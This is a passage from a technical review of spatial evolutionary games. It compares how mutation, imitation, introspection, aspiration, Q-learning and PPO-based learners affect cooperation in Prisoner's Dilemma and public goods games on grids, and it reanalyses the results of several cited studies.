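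*How mutation affects evolutionary games on graphs* (Allen, Traulsen and colleagues, 2012) calculates this dilution exactly for a different copying rule. In the game, each cooperator loses a payoff of c to give a neighbour a benefit of b. A randomly chosen agent copies a neighbour's strategy, and is slightly more likely to copy a neighbour with a higher payoff. With probability u, it instead picks cooperation or defection at random. Allen and colleagues call cooperation favoured if cooperators make up more than half of the population in the long run.

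The result depends on q, the chance that two neighbours inherited their strategy from a common source with no mutation in between. The formulas give these values for an infinite square grid with four neighbours per agent.

| Mutation rate u | q | Cooperation favoured if b/c exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | close to 1 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 0.65 | 4.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 4.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 5.59 |

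Even at u = 0.001, more than a third of neighbouring pairs have lost their common descent, but the threshold hardly changes. Mutation has to be frequent to do serious harm here. The derivation assumes that payoffs only weakly influence copying, so the numbers do not apply to the Fermi rule at the usual low noise.

Frequent mutation also harms cooperation in simulations with stronger selection. *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (2025) reports that cooperation can collapse at high mutation rates because defectors keep appearing inside clusters of cooperators. In *Roles of mutation rate and co-existence of multiple strategy updating rules* (2019), mutation mostly lowered cooperation, and populations made up largely of imitators were the most vulnerable.

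Very rare mutation can instead correct an error caused by small grids. *Mutation mitigates finite-size effects in spatial evolutionary games* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2024) studies a public goods game in which agents may also opt out for a fixed payoff. At r = 2.02, defectors died out by chance on a 200 by 200 grid, although all three strategies coexist on a 2,000 by 2,000 grid. With μ = 0.000001, defectors reappeared and the small grid gave the same shares as the large one. Without mutation, every grid from 50 by 50 to 800 by 800 gave the same wrong result, so agreement between several grid sizes does not guarantee that a result is correct.

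On the 200 by 200 grid, useful mutation rates ran from about 10^−7 to 10^−4 at r = 2.02, but only up to 10^−5 at r = 4.6, where opting out was the strategy at risk of being lost. Higher rates changed the dynamics, and the common choice of 0.001 was too high in both cases. In a variant with eight strategies, Shen and colleagues found no suitable rate for a 50 by 50 grid. Mutation also helps only if the lost strategy can spread again from a few mutants. Defectors can easily do this in a population of cooperators, but lone cooperators among defectors usually cannot.

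Even a tiny mutation rate can change the outcome. *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (2010) adds agents who give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors. Small mutation rates usually changed little, but in one case a rate of 10^−6 gave cooperators who punish an enormous advantage over those who do not. The occasional mutant defector was enough to cause this because only the punishers do well against defectors.

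Some models need a further mechanism to sustain cooperation. In *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions* (2009), 481 individuals were placed on a partly empty grid, half of them cooperators and half defectors. When they only imitated with noise, everyone eventually defected. When they could also move in search of better payoffs, cooperators could escape defectors, and cooperative clusters kept adapting.

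### Rules based on an agent's own payoff

An agent that does not copy can become a cooperator without seeing one. Three such rules are common, and all can use the same Fermi function as imitation.

**Noisy best response**, also called the myopic rule, compares what an agent earns with what it could earn.

1. Pick an agent X at random and work out its payoff.
2. Work out what X would earn with the other strategy if its neighbours kept theirs.
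3. Let X switch with probability 1/(1 + exp((current payoff − alternative payoff)/K)).

**Introspection** also compares an agent's payoff with what it would have earned otherwise.

1. Pick a player at random.
2. Pick one of the strategies it is not using, also at random.
3. Let it switch with the same probability as above.

With two strategies, this is the same rule as noisy best response. The separate name comes from work on games whose players differ.

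**Aspiration** compares an agent's payoff with a target.

1. Pick a player at random and work out its payoff.
2. Let it switch with probability 1/(1 + exp((current payoff − target)/K)).

An aspiring agent is more likely to switch strategies when it is dissatisfied, but it does not know whether the other strategy would be better. If everybody defects and earns 0, an agent with a target of 1 switches with probability 88% at K = 0.5. A new cooperator that also earns 0 is equally dissatisfied and soon switches back. If the target is very high, agents are dissatisfied whichever strategy they play, so they keep switching and cooperation settles near one half.

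#### What happens to universal defection

Under noisy best response, how easily the population leaves the all-defector state depends on incentives. In the spatial public goods game, an agent that starts cooperating changes its own payoff by r − 5, so it will probably switch if r is above 5 but will switch only by mistake if r is below 5. Without noise (K = 0), it never switches when r is below 5, so universal defection is absorbing for these agents too, this time because it is a Nash equilibrium.

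The one-parameter Prisoner's Dilemma is an exception, because a lone cooperator earns 0 whether it cooperates or defects, so it switches with probability one half at every positive K. *Ordering in spatial evolutionary games for pairwise collective strategy updates* (Szabó, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) compared noisy best response with imitation on a square grid at K = 0.25, without self-play. Under imitation, cooperators died out above a temptation of T = 1.074. Under noisy best response, they still made up about 0.23 of the population at much higher temptations.

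The surviving cooperators were surrounded by defectors and earned nothing. They lasted because defecting would have earned them nothing either, not because of spatial reciprocity. An agent with even one cooperating neighbour would gain by defecting, so cooperators were rarely next to each other.

The effect disappears if cooperating among defectors earns noticeably less than defecting. With a sucker's payoff of −0.1, a lone cooperator on this grid earns −0.4, and a defector surrounded by defectors switches to cooperating with probability 17% at K = 0.25. With a sucker's payoff of −0.5, the probability is 0.03%. Anyone who finds non-imitating agents cooperating at P = S = 0 should repeat the test with a negative S.

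What an agent tries to maximise can matter as much as whether it copies. Szabó and colleagues also tested a rule under which two neighbours consider changing strategy together to raise their joint payoff. Because a new cooperator counts the benefit to its partner, universal defection breaks down whenever T + 4S is above zero. In the one-parameter game, cooperators and defectors formed a chessboard pattern once T exceeded 1.41, with about half the agents cooperating.

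Mistakes are useful in some games. In a Snowdrift game with T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, noisy best responders gradually formed one large chessboard, which gives the population its highest total payoff. When Szabó and colleagues allowed only switches that raised an agent's payoff, they created new states that the population could not leave, and it froze after about 15 steps into a patchwork of small chessboards.

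### The cooperation ceiling

Foster and colleagues ask how much cooperation a rule can produce once mutation has removed the absorbing states. They distinguish extrinsic rules, in which players look at what others earn, from intrinsic rules, in which players look only at their own payoffs or targets. A rule is purely extrinsic if it meets three conditions.

- The chance of a switch depends only on payoffs in the current population, and never on what anyone would earn after the switch.
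- Higher payoffs for those who already use the new strategy make the switch more likely (or at least no less likely), and higher payoffs for everyone else never do.
- The rule has no built-in preference for either strategy.

The Fermi rule and the Moran process both work by copying. In the Moran process, players copy someone chosen from the whole population, and players with higher payoffs are more likely to be chosen. Noisy best response, introspection and aspiration are rules that do not involve copying other players.

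Foster and colleagues prove an upper bound on cooperation under these rules in two-strategy games. If each defector earns more than each cooperator in every mixed state, and mutation favours neither strategy, then cooperators make up at most half of the population on average in the long run. The theorem also requires the rule to behave neutrally when all payoffs are equal, as the Fermi rule and the Moran process both do.

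The proof compares the population with a neutral one.

1. Take the same process but give every player the same payoff. Under the Fermi rule, the decision whether to copy is then always a coin flip.
2. Swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" changes nothing in the neutral process, so its long-run share of cooperators is exactly one half.
3. In the real process, defectors earn more. From any given state, it is therefore no more likely than the neutral process to gain a cooperator, and no less likely to lose one.
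4. Start both processes from the same state and link their random draws. In the neutral process, having more cooperators now never leads to fewer later. The real population can therefore never get ahead of the neutral one, and its long-run share is at most one half.

#### Why r cancels out

The theorem covers cases in which every player would gain by cooperating. In a public goods game played by one well-mixed group of N players, everyone receives the same share of the pool. A cooperator has also paid 1, so

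defector's payoff − cooperator's payoff = 1,

whatever r is. The Fermi rule uses only this difference. At K = 0.5, a cooperator that compares itself with a defector copies it with probability 88%, and a defector copies a cooperator with probability 12%. Raising r makes everyone richer but leaves these probabilities unchanged.

An introspective player instead compares two payoffs of its own, and by cooperating it gains r/N − 1. Its long-run chance of cooperating is

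(1 − 2μ)/(1 + exp((1 − r/N)/K)) + μ,

where μ is the chance of mutating to each strategy. Take a large group with r = 1.3N, K = 0.5 and μ = 0.05. Each player would gain 0.3 by cooperating, and introspective players do so 63% of the time. Among imitators the share of cooperators settles at about 7%, as it would at any other r.

#### The numerical test

Foster and colleagues computed the long-run share of cooperators for groups of two to eight players with unequal contributions, varying the mutation rate, the sensitivity to payoffs and r. The table gives the percentage of settings in which the share exceeded one half.

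| Rule | Settings | All r | r below N | r above N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moran process | 28,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fermi imitation | 28,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Introspection | 28,000 | 36% | 0% | 90% |
| Aspiration | 280,000 | 36% | 0% | 90% |

The two columns on the right are more informative than the overall 36%, which depends on how many of the chosen values of r lay above N. The 10% of settings above N that did not exceed one half are probably those with zero sensitivity to payoffs, where every decision is a coin flip. Zero was one of the ten sensitivity values in the sweep.

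Simulations with 100 players showed the same pattern, though the share of cooperators under the aspiration rule only just exceeded one half. That share also depended on the target. With a low target, defectors were content to keep defecting, while with a very high one no player was content and the share fell back towards one half.

Intrinsic rules exceed the ceiling only when r is above N, where each player does better by cooperating. Below N, where private and common interests conflict, cooperation under these rules never exceeded one half. In populations that mixed introspective and Moran players, adding introspective players reduced cooperation when r was below N. The theorem therefore shows that imitation can keep players defecting against their own interest, but not that intrinsic rules solve social dilemmas.

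### Imitators beyond the ceiling

The theorem does not apply to the grid, because clustering violates its central assumption. In the two-by-two block above, each cooperator earns 4.68 at r = 4.4, while the defectors beside it earn 4.4 and those far away earn 0. Neighbouring agents also share only two of their five groups, so r does not cancel.

Cooperators can therefore make up more than half of a population of imitators on a grid, as they do under the Fermi rule without mutation once r passes 3.98 at K = 0.5. Allen and colleagues give an exact example with mutation, in which cooperators pass one half under a local copying rule once b/c exceeds the thresholds given earlier. Allen and colleagues also studied a rule that chooses a successful agent from the whole population and copies its strategy onto a random neighbour. Under that rule, however, cooperators never exceed one half at any mutation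 rate, even on a grid, because the help an agent gives its neighbours makes them more likely to replace it.

The grid makes no difference to noisy best responders in the spatial public goods game. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) shows that players' long-run choices are statistically independent in games where a player's gain from switching does not depend on what others do. The spatial public goods game is one of these, because an agent always gains 5 − r by defecting. Without mutation, each agent cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp((5 − r)/K)), whatever its neighbours do, and clusters form only by chance.

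The following table compares the two kinds of agent on the same grid at K = 0.5, without mutation.

| r | Imitators, random start | Imitators, all-defector start | Noisy best response, any start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 3.98 | 50% | 0% | 12% |
| 5 | over 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 6 | 100% | 0% | 88% |

When everyone starts as a defector, noisy best responders cooperate more than imitators at every r, because imitators cannot leave universal defection. From a random start, imitators cooperate much more than noisy best responders at r = 3.98, where clusters protect cooperators and an agent following its own payoff usually defects. Which kind of agent appears more cooperative therefore depends on both the starting state and r.

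## What Q-learning agents do on the same grids

A noisy best responder calculates what it would earn by switching strategy, whereas a Q-learner has to find out by trying. The Q-learner keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, with a row for each situation it can recognise (a state) and a column for each action. Each Q-value estimates the immediate and later rewards from taking that action in that state.

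### One turn of the algorithm

In the simplest version, which researchers call self-regarding, the state is the agent's own last action. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025) uses this version for the one-parameter game on a four-neighbour grid.

1. The agent looks up the row for its current state.
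2. With probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value in that row.
3. It plays its neighbours, and its payoff is its reward.
4. It moves to its new state and updates the Q-value of the action it took:

new Q-value = (1 − α) × old Q-value + α × (reward + γ × highest Q-value in the new state's row).

The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Mangold and colleagues use α = 0.75, γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, and start all Q-values at zero.

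For an example, suppose an agent that has just defected has this table.

| Last action | Q-value of cooperating | Q-value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 2 | 1.8 |
| Defected | 1.5 | 2 |

It would normally defect, because 2 is more than 1.5, but this time it explores and happens to cooperate. One neighbour cooperates too, so its reward is 1. In its new state the highest Q-value is 2. The Q-value of cooperating after a defection therefore changes from 1.5 to

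0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × (1 + 0.8 × 2) = 2.325.

The Q-value of cooperating is now higher than that of defecting, so the agent will normally cooperate the next time it is in that state. At b = 1.4 it would have earned 1.4 by defecting, but it doesn't learn this because it updates only the Q-value of the action it took.

### Why they can leave universal defection

An agent cooperates half the time when it explores, so one whose Q-table favours defection still cooperates with probability ε/2. On a 100 by 100 grid at ε = 0.02, about 100 agents in a population of defectors cooperate in each Monte Carlo step. Exploration therefore has the same effect as mutation, and universal defection is not an absorbing state.

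A defector can also switch to cooperating without exploring. Among defectors, defecting earns nothing, so each turn multiplies the Q-value of defecting by 1 − α(1 − γ), which is 0.85 with the settings above. If that Q-value is 2 and the Q-value of cooperating is still 0.5 from earlier rewards, the agent will cooperate after nine turns.

Without exploration, however, the population can get stuck in universal defection. Suppose everyone defects, and in that state every agent's Q-value for cooperating is negative and lower than its Q-value for defecting. The Q-value for defecting then moves towards zero and never falls below the one for cooperating, so nobody cooperates again. Q-values like these can arise when lone cooperators lose by cooperating, as they do in the public goods game when r is below 5.

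If the exploration rate ε decays, the outcome depends on how fast. When ε falls in proportion to 1/time, agents explore less and less often but never stop. When ε starts at 0.02 and halves every 1,000 turns, each agent makes only about 29 random choices in total, on average, and the population may be trapped after the last of them.

The starting Q-tables also matter, because an escape from universal defection is evidence of learning only if the tables favoured defection at the start. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, fill the tables with random numbers between 0 and 1. If a population with such tables starts in universal defection, about half the agents will cooperate on their first free choice, before they have learned anything. If all Q-values start at zero, the first choice depends on how the program breaks ties.

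### Cooperation under rising temptation

Mangold and colleagues ran self-regarding learners for 20,000 steps on 100 by 100 grids with different shares of empty sites, averaging ten runs per setting. Cooperation never fell to zero at any density as b rose from 1 to 2. In their explanation, agents learn that nobody earns anything when everyone defects, so the population settles into a mixture of cooperation and defection.

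A simpler explanation is that P = S = 0, so an agent facing a defector earns the same whether it cooperates or defects. Cooperators also survived because of this tie in Szabó and colleagues' model of noisy best responders. Exploration adds about another 1% of cooperators.

The results on sparse grids support this reading. Cooperation increased as the share of occupied sites fell, which Mangold and colleagues attribute to isolated agents who in effect flip a coin to decide whether to cooperate. When 10% of sites are occupied, about 66% of agents have no neighbours, so these coin flips alone would make about a third of the population cooperate.

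### The public goods sweeps

The public goods game is a better test because lone cooperators do lose in it below r = 5. *GRPO-GCC* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Q-learning as a baseline for a neural-network learner on a 200 by 200 grid, with defectors in one half and cooperators in the other. About 30% of Q-learners cooperated at r = 3 and 41% at r = 4, but never more than 60%, even at r = 6. Among imitators using the Fermi rule, none cooperated at r = 3 and all did at r = 6.

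Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) report the same ceiling in *PPO-ACT* and attribute it to the Q-table's inability to represent spatial correlations. This limitation can't explain the result at r = 6, because cooperating there raises an agent's own payoff by 1 whatever its neighbours do. The agent therefore needs no spatial information to make the best choice.

The Q-learning results look more like the product of noisy decisions. In the previous section, noisy best responders cooperated with probability 1/(1 + exp((5 − r)/K)). Setting K to 2.4, about five times the usual noise, closely reproduces the Q-learning results.

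| r | Q-learners | Noisy best response, K = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 41% | 40% |
| 6 | at most 60% | 60% |

This curve is symmetrical around r = 5, so the 41% of agents who cooperate at r = 4 and the roughly 40% who defect at r = 6 may be making the same kind of mistake. A good fit to three points does not prove this, but it does mean the cooperation at r = 3 needs no special explanation.

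Such mistakes are easy to make in this game because the agent has to detect a gain of 1 in a noisy payoff. If the twelve other agents who affect its payoff each cooperate at random half the time, that payoff has a standard deviation of 3.6 at r = 6. With a constant learning rate, an action's Q-value mostly reflects the last 1/α or so rewards for that action, so the noise never fully averages out. Even at α = 0.1 and with no weight on the future, each estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.8.

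Exploration alone is unlikely to explain these cooperation levels. If all the Q-tables favoured defection at r = 3, ε would have to be 0.6 to produce 30% cooperation. If they all favoured cooperation at r = 6, ε would have to be 0.8 to reduce cooperation to 60%. Most of the studies here use an ε of 0.01 or 0.02.

Slow convergence is harder to rule out. In *PPO-ACT*, cooperation at r = 4 fluctuated around 42% throughout 10,000 iterations, almost the same level as in *GRPO-GCC*, where training lasted only 1,000 iterations. The similarity suggests lasting noise in the Q-tables, though the learning could also be extremely slow.

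### A test that would decide

In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) study permanent cooperators and defectors who learn where to move on a ring. The exploration rate falls from 0.3 to 0.01 during training, which lasts about 80,000 decisions per agent. They then freeze the Q-tables and observe the population in a new run, to separate what the agents have learned from the process of learning. Some of the movement patterns changed with further training, so Zhang and Zhao treat those patterns as products of the training history rather than final outcomes.

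The same method would work for agents that choose whether to cooperate. Researchers could let both exploration and the learning rate decay, save the Q-tables after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rounds, and then run the agents with each set of tables frozen and ε = 0. A self-regarding agent with a frozen table soon settles into always cooperating, always defecting or alternating, so the share of cooperators directly shows what the agents have learned.

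| Result with frozen tables | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Cooperation at r = 3 disappears as soon as exploration stops | Exploration was producing it |
| With longer training, cooperation falls towards 0% at r = 3 and rises towards 100% at r = 6 | The agents had not finished learning |
| Cooperation reaches 100% at r = 6 but persists at r = 3 | The agents learned to cooperate at r = 3 |

The learning rate has to decay because otherwise the frozen tables would preserve whatever noise they contained at that moment.

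### Learners that see their neighbours

The evidence for learned cooperation is better when agents' state includes what their neighbours did. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, each agent knows only whether cooperators among its four neighbours outnumber, equal or trail defectors, and its reward comes from the group centred on itself. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, cooperation began to rise at r = 3.29. Imitators at K = 0.1 needed r = 4.59, or 4.80 when they all updated at once, as the learners did. The size of the learners' advantage depends on which imitators they are compared with, since cooperators among Perc's imitators survived from r = 3.74 in the five-group game at K = 0.5.

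Zheng and colleagues explain the result by examining the state in which defectors are the majority. At r = 3.32, an agent with four defecting neighbours earns −0.34 by cooperating. If one neighbour cooperates, the agent earns 0.33 by cooperating and 0.66 by defecting. Defecting earns more immediately but tends to lead back to everyone defecting, so an agent that gives weight to the future sometimes prefers to cooperate. A typical agent's preference kept switching between cooperation and defection, and favoured defection most of the time.

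Cooperation disappeared when γ was small or α was large. Leftover exploration can't explain this, because ε was the same throughout. The dependence on γ suggests the agents had learned something about the consequences of their actions.

*Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) examines how much information about neighbours is useful. The agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.1 and S = −0.1 on a 50 by 50 grid and knew exactly how many neighbours had cooperated. Each run lasted two million rounds. As the number of neighbours increased from 1 to 12, cooperation rose to a peak at about three neighbours and then declined.

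- With one neighbour, agents almost always defected, and Ku and colleagues attribute the remaining cooperation entirely to exploration.
- With three, an agent typically cooperated for about 6 rounds in a row and defected for about 15.
- With twelve, cooperation lasted about one round at a time. Agents switched in 14% of rounds, far more often than exploration would make them.

Ku and colleagues conclude that agents with many neighbours had not finished learning even after two million rounds, because they rarely visited many of their 13 states. A higher learning rate increased cooperation in large neighbourhoods and reduced it in small ones, which fits this explanation. Cooperation was negligible for every neighbourhood size when γ was 0.7 or less.

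Even with three or four neighbours, the average Q-values favoured defection in every state. Cooperation came from a minority of agents whose own Q-values favoured it, so population averages can hide these agents.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of information, because agents with more neighbours also have more partners. If each agent draws its neighbours independently, an agent that watches one neighbour has a 25% chance of being watched in return, compared with 100% when everyone watches all four. Agents can hardly learn to reciprocate with someone who doesn't see them. Keeping four partners and varying only the number of states would better isolate the effect of information.

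### Why this is not spatial reciprocity

Q-learners do not seem to need clusters to cooperate. Zheng and colleagues found cooperators scattered evenly across the grid. Their share fell from one half to a steady level, without the later recovery typical of imitators. *GRPO-GCC* also reports no noticeable clustering among Q-learners at r = 4.

Ku and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall of cooperation with a calculation that ignores the agents' positions. The calculation used agents' preferences taken from the simulations and was less accurate for two to four neighbours, where adjacent agents' choices were correlated, but it suggests that compact clusters are not essential. On networks where a few agents have very many neighbours, these hubs nearly always defected, whereas hubs among imitators usually sustain cooperation.

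*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) explains that reinforcement learners can be insensitive to the network because they do not observe one another. This applies to self-regarding learners but not to those whose states include their neighbours' actions.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes two exceptions. In one study, spatial reciprocity emerged when agents played and learned within overlapping neighbourhoods. In another, neural-network Q-learners formed growing clusters as the discount factor rose.

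Clusters among learning agents also don't necessarily help anyone. In Zhang and Zhao's model, cooperators learned to gather where the shared resource was richest, and the clusters disappeared when Zhang and Zhao removed this preference from the learned rules. The number of cooperators was fixed, so they could not die out and clustering could not improve their survival. The crowding it caused left the population worse off than random movement did.

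### Two paradigms or two tools

The 2026 review argues that reinforcement learning should be treated as a separate paradigm from imitation. Imitators need to know what their neighbours earn, which people often don't know, and they judge a strategy by its current payoff. Reinforcement learners use their own experience and can value future rewards. The review applies reinforcement learning to cooperation, trust, fairness and resource sharing.

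The paper also cites experiments in which imitation accounted for about 62% of people's strategic choices and left up to 38% of strategy changes unexplained. Other experiments found that people respond more to what others do than to what they earn. These findings count against pure payoff-based copying, but they are weak evidence for Q-learning, because imitation still explains most choices and mutation or noisy best response could explain the rest. Ku and colleagues' agents also played for two million rounds, far more than any human subject could.

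The review acknowledges that direct behavioural tests of reinforcement learning are scarce and that other models of limited rationality may reproduce the same human behaviour. It concludes that the two paradigms are complementary and that the choice between them depends on the system under study. So if Q-learners cooperate more in simulations, that does not make them the better model of people.

### Hybrids

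If people both imitate and learn from experience, a model could combine the two. Whether its agents can leave universal defection depends on how it combines them.

| Design | Is universal defection absorbing? |
|---|---|
| Some agents are Q-learners and the rest imitate | No, if the learners explore |
| Each agent sometimes uses Q-learning and sometimes copies | No, if it explores when using Q-learning |
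| Q-learning decides whether to copy, and no action is "cooperate" | Yes, at any exploration rate |

In the first design, the learners introduce cooperation among the imitators, much as mutation would. If 10% of agents on a 100 by 100 grid are learners with ε = 0.01, exploration produces at least five cooperators per round on average. As with mutation, those cooperators may return to defecting before any imitator copies them.

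Mangold and colleagues tested the third design, in which agents learned when to copy the neighbour with the highest payoff and when to move to an empty site. Neither action can create a cooperator in a population of defectors, so the agents could get stuck in universal defection permanently, even though they explored 15% of the time. At b = 1.4, cooperation collapsed at almost every density and rate of movement, except when movement was slow and about 59% of sites were occupied. Under those conditions, cooperators could form clusters that resisted invasion.

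Adding a third action, staying put and keeping one's strategy, let cooperation survive in conditions where it had collapsed before. Agents that chose this action formed a barrier between the agents that copied and the defectors. Populations still could not leave universal defection once they reached it, but fewer reached it.

According to the review, studies of mixed rules, including Q-learning combined with Fermi copying, often find a mixing ratio at which cooperation is higher than under either rule alone. Mixing can also reduce cooperation. *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games* (2017) combined imitation with a rule that can introduce new strategies, using 10,000 agents on a square grid. For temptation T between 0.8 and 1.04, some mixed populations cooperated less than populations using either rule alone. The same happened on a triangular grid for T between 0.95 and 1.25.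 A study that tests a hybrid at only one temptation or one mixing ratio could therefore report either a benefit or a loss.

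## Deep reinforcement learners started from all defection

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the Q-table with a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. In five papers from 2025 and 2026, such learners played the spatial public goods game in groups of five on 200 by 200 grids. Each paper includes runs in which all 40,000 agents start as defectors, and each reports that the population reached full or nearly full cooperation when the enhancement factor r was high enough. Imitators using the Fermi rule would have defected forever from the same start.

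Zhaoqilin Yang of Guizhou University is an author of all five papers. The papers share most of their set-up, so they do not independently confirm one another.

### Policy-gradient learning

A Q-learner estimates the value of each action, while a policy-gradient learner has a network that directly outputs a probability of cooperating. Training adjusts the network's weights so that well-rewarded actions become more probable. The most common policy-gradient method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

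1. Each agent feeds the network a description of its situation. In *TUC-PPO* this consists of the agent's current action, the number of its neighbours who cooperate and the share of cooperators on the whole grid.
2. The network, called the actor, returns a probability of cooperating, and the agent draws its action at random with that probability.
3. All agents play and receive their rewards.
4. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward an agent in that situation can expect, now and later. The amount by which an action did better or worse than this estimate is its advantage.
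5. The algorithm changes the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. PPO gives no credit for changing an action's probability by more than about 20% at a time, which keeps learning stable.

PPO also adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the actor for remaining unpredictable. Its weight is small, 0.001 or 0.01 in the main experiments.

*MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) states that all agents share one actor, and the other papers' formulas also contain a single set of weights. One policy therefore acts in 40,000 places. When cooperation benefits some agents, training makes all agents in similar situations more likely to cooperate, wherever they are on the grid. Cooperation does not need to spread from neighbour to neighbour, which helps explain why these populations often change completely within a few dozen iterations.

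Two of the papers use variants of PPO. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), the critic takes the whole grid as input during training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. Instead, each agent samples eight candidate actions, and the algorithm compares each action's reward with the average for all eight.

### The five experiments

Each paper adds an ingredient to the basic method.

- **PPO-ACT** trains in two phases. The agents first learn for 1,000 iterations at r = 5 and then continue at a lower r. Between the phases, the program resets their actions but keeps the trained network. The reward is always the ordinary payoff.
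- **TUC-PPO** mixes each agent's payoff with a "team" reward that only cooperators can earn. It also adds a penalty to the training objective when the average team reward falls below 0.5.
- **GRPO-GCC** multiplies cooperators' payoffs by 1 + g(1 − g), where g is the share of cooperators on the grid. The bonus peaks at 25% when half the agents cooperate and disappears when all or none do.
- **MAPPO-LCR** adds 0.75 to an agent's reward for every cooperator in the group centred on it, including the agent itself.
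- **LMFPPO-UBP**, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LMFPPO-UBP*, introduced, deducts 0.5 from a defector's reward for every cooperating neighbour. The network also receives the average action of the four neighbours, though this adds no information because it already receives the number who cooperate.

The table gives the results when every agent starts as a defector.

| Method | Lower r | Higher r |
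|---|---|---|
| PPO-ACT, second phase | – | r = 4.8: all cooperate within 10 iterations |
| TUC-PPO | r = 3.0: rises to about 50%, then falls to 0 | r = 3.5: all cooperate within 40 iterations |
| GRPO-GCC | r = 3.6: cooperators become the majority | r = 4.6: about 98% cooperate within 50 iterations |
| MAPPO-LCR | r = 4.1: no cooperation | r = 4.7: all cooperate before iteration 90 |
| LMFPPO-UBP | r = 4.0: rises to about 55%, then falls to 0 | r = 4.5: all cooperate within 30 iterations |
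| Fermi rule | 0 | 0 |

The papers explain the contrast by the fact that imitators need a cooperating neighbour to copy, which is true at every r.

The learners also differ from imitators because an actor that gives cooperation some probability can try it when nobody else cooperates. If its reward rises, training makes cooperation more likely. With ordinary payoffs and r above the own-payoff threshold of 5, this should be enough for a population to escape universal defection. But all five experiments that started from all defection used an r of 5 or below, where untrained networks and, in four of the papers, altered rewards helped the learners.

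### The first round

At the start of training, the actor network's weights are random, so it usually gives cooperation and defection similar probabilities. Starting every agent as a defector determines the actions the network first receives as input, but does not bias it towards defection. After one round, about half of the 40,000 agents cooperate.

The results at low r show this clearly. In TUC-PPO at r = 3.0 and LMFPPO-UBP at r = 4.0, cooperation jumped to around half and then died out as the agents learned. For MAPPO-LCR at r = 4.7, Yang and colleagues say that the first round contains random cooperative actions because the network is untrained, but they report that cooperation never appears at r = 4.1. Since r cannot affect what agents do before they receive any reward, the run at r = 4.1 presumably also began with a burst of cooperation that was too brief to notice on the plot.

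An untrained network thus produces about 20,000 cooperators at once, while mutation at a rate of 0.001 produces about 40 per step. Cooperators among imitating agents also survive if a random half of the grid cooperates at the start and r is above the threshold for imitators. So these experiments compare learners that in effect start from a half-cooperating grid with imitators that start from a grid without cooperators.

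A stricter test would start from a network that had already learned to defect. Of these experiments, only PPO-ACT's second phase starts from a trained network, but that network had learned at r = 5, where defecting has no advantage.

### What cooperation pays under the altered rewards

The other question is whether the learners still face a social dilemma, which can be worked out from the papers' reward formulas. The papers do not report the thresholds below, which are calculated from those formulas and are based only on the immediate reward.

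With ordinary payoffs, the gain from cooperating is r − 5, so an agent that follows its own reward should switch from defection to cooperation at r = 5, as plain PPO, MAPPO and GRPO all do. In 50 runs at each r, Yang and colleagues found that plain MAPPO always ended in full defection below r = 5 and in full cooperation above it. At exactly 5, where the gain is zero, an average of 42.5% of agents cooperated. MAPPO's critic takes the whole grid as input, but this did not make agents cooperate at any lower r.

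#### MAPPO-LCR

The bonus of 0.75 per cooperator includes the agent's own cooperation. The bonus from its neighbours' cooperation is the same whatever the agent does, so it drops out of the comparison, and

gain from cooperating = r − 5 + 0.75.

This is positive when r is above 4.25, even if nobody else cooperates. All 50 runs ended in full defection at r = 4.3 and in full cooperation at r = 4.4, so the observed switch is close to the calculated one. The small difference is not fully explained. The gain at r = 4.3 is only 0.05, which is hard to detect in noisy payoffs, but noise alone should have let some runs end in cooperation.

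At r = 4.7, where the all-defector start led to full cooperation, each agent gained 0.45 by cooperating, while at r = 4.1 each agent lost 0.15 by cooperating. In both cases the agents learned the action with the higher individual payoff. Above r = 4.25, the game is no longer a social dilemma for the learners.

#### LMFPPO-UBP

A defector with n cooperating neighbours loses 0.5n, so

gain from cooperating = r − 5 + 0.5n.

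With no cooperating neighbours, the gain is r − 5, as in the ordinary game. With two cooperating neighbours, the gain is positive when r is above 4. Agents have two on average when half of all agents cooperate at random. In 50 runs per setting, the average share of cooperators was about a quarter at r = 4.1 and reached 100% at r = 4.4.

Yang and colleagues also tried penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 per neighbour. The same calculation gives thresholds of 4.8, 4.4 and 3.6, and they observed 4.9, 4.5 and 4.1. The formula correctly predicts that the threshold falls as the penalty rises, but its prediction is too low for large penalties. At a penalty of 1.1, the population cooperated fully at r = 3.0 and collapsed at 3.1, so chance also seems to play a part.

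#### GRPO-GCC

This bonus depends on the whole population. Suppose half the agents are cooperators, placed at random. An agent's five groups have 20 places for other members, and cooperators fill 10 of them on average.

1. A defector earns 10 × r/5 = 2r.
2. A cooperator earns r − 5 more, or 3r − 5, before the bonus.
3. The bonus multiplies this by 1.25.
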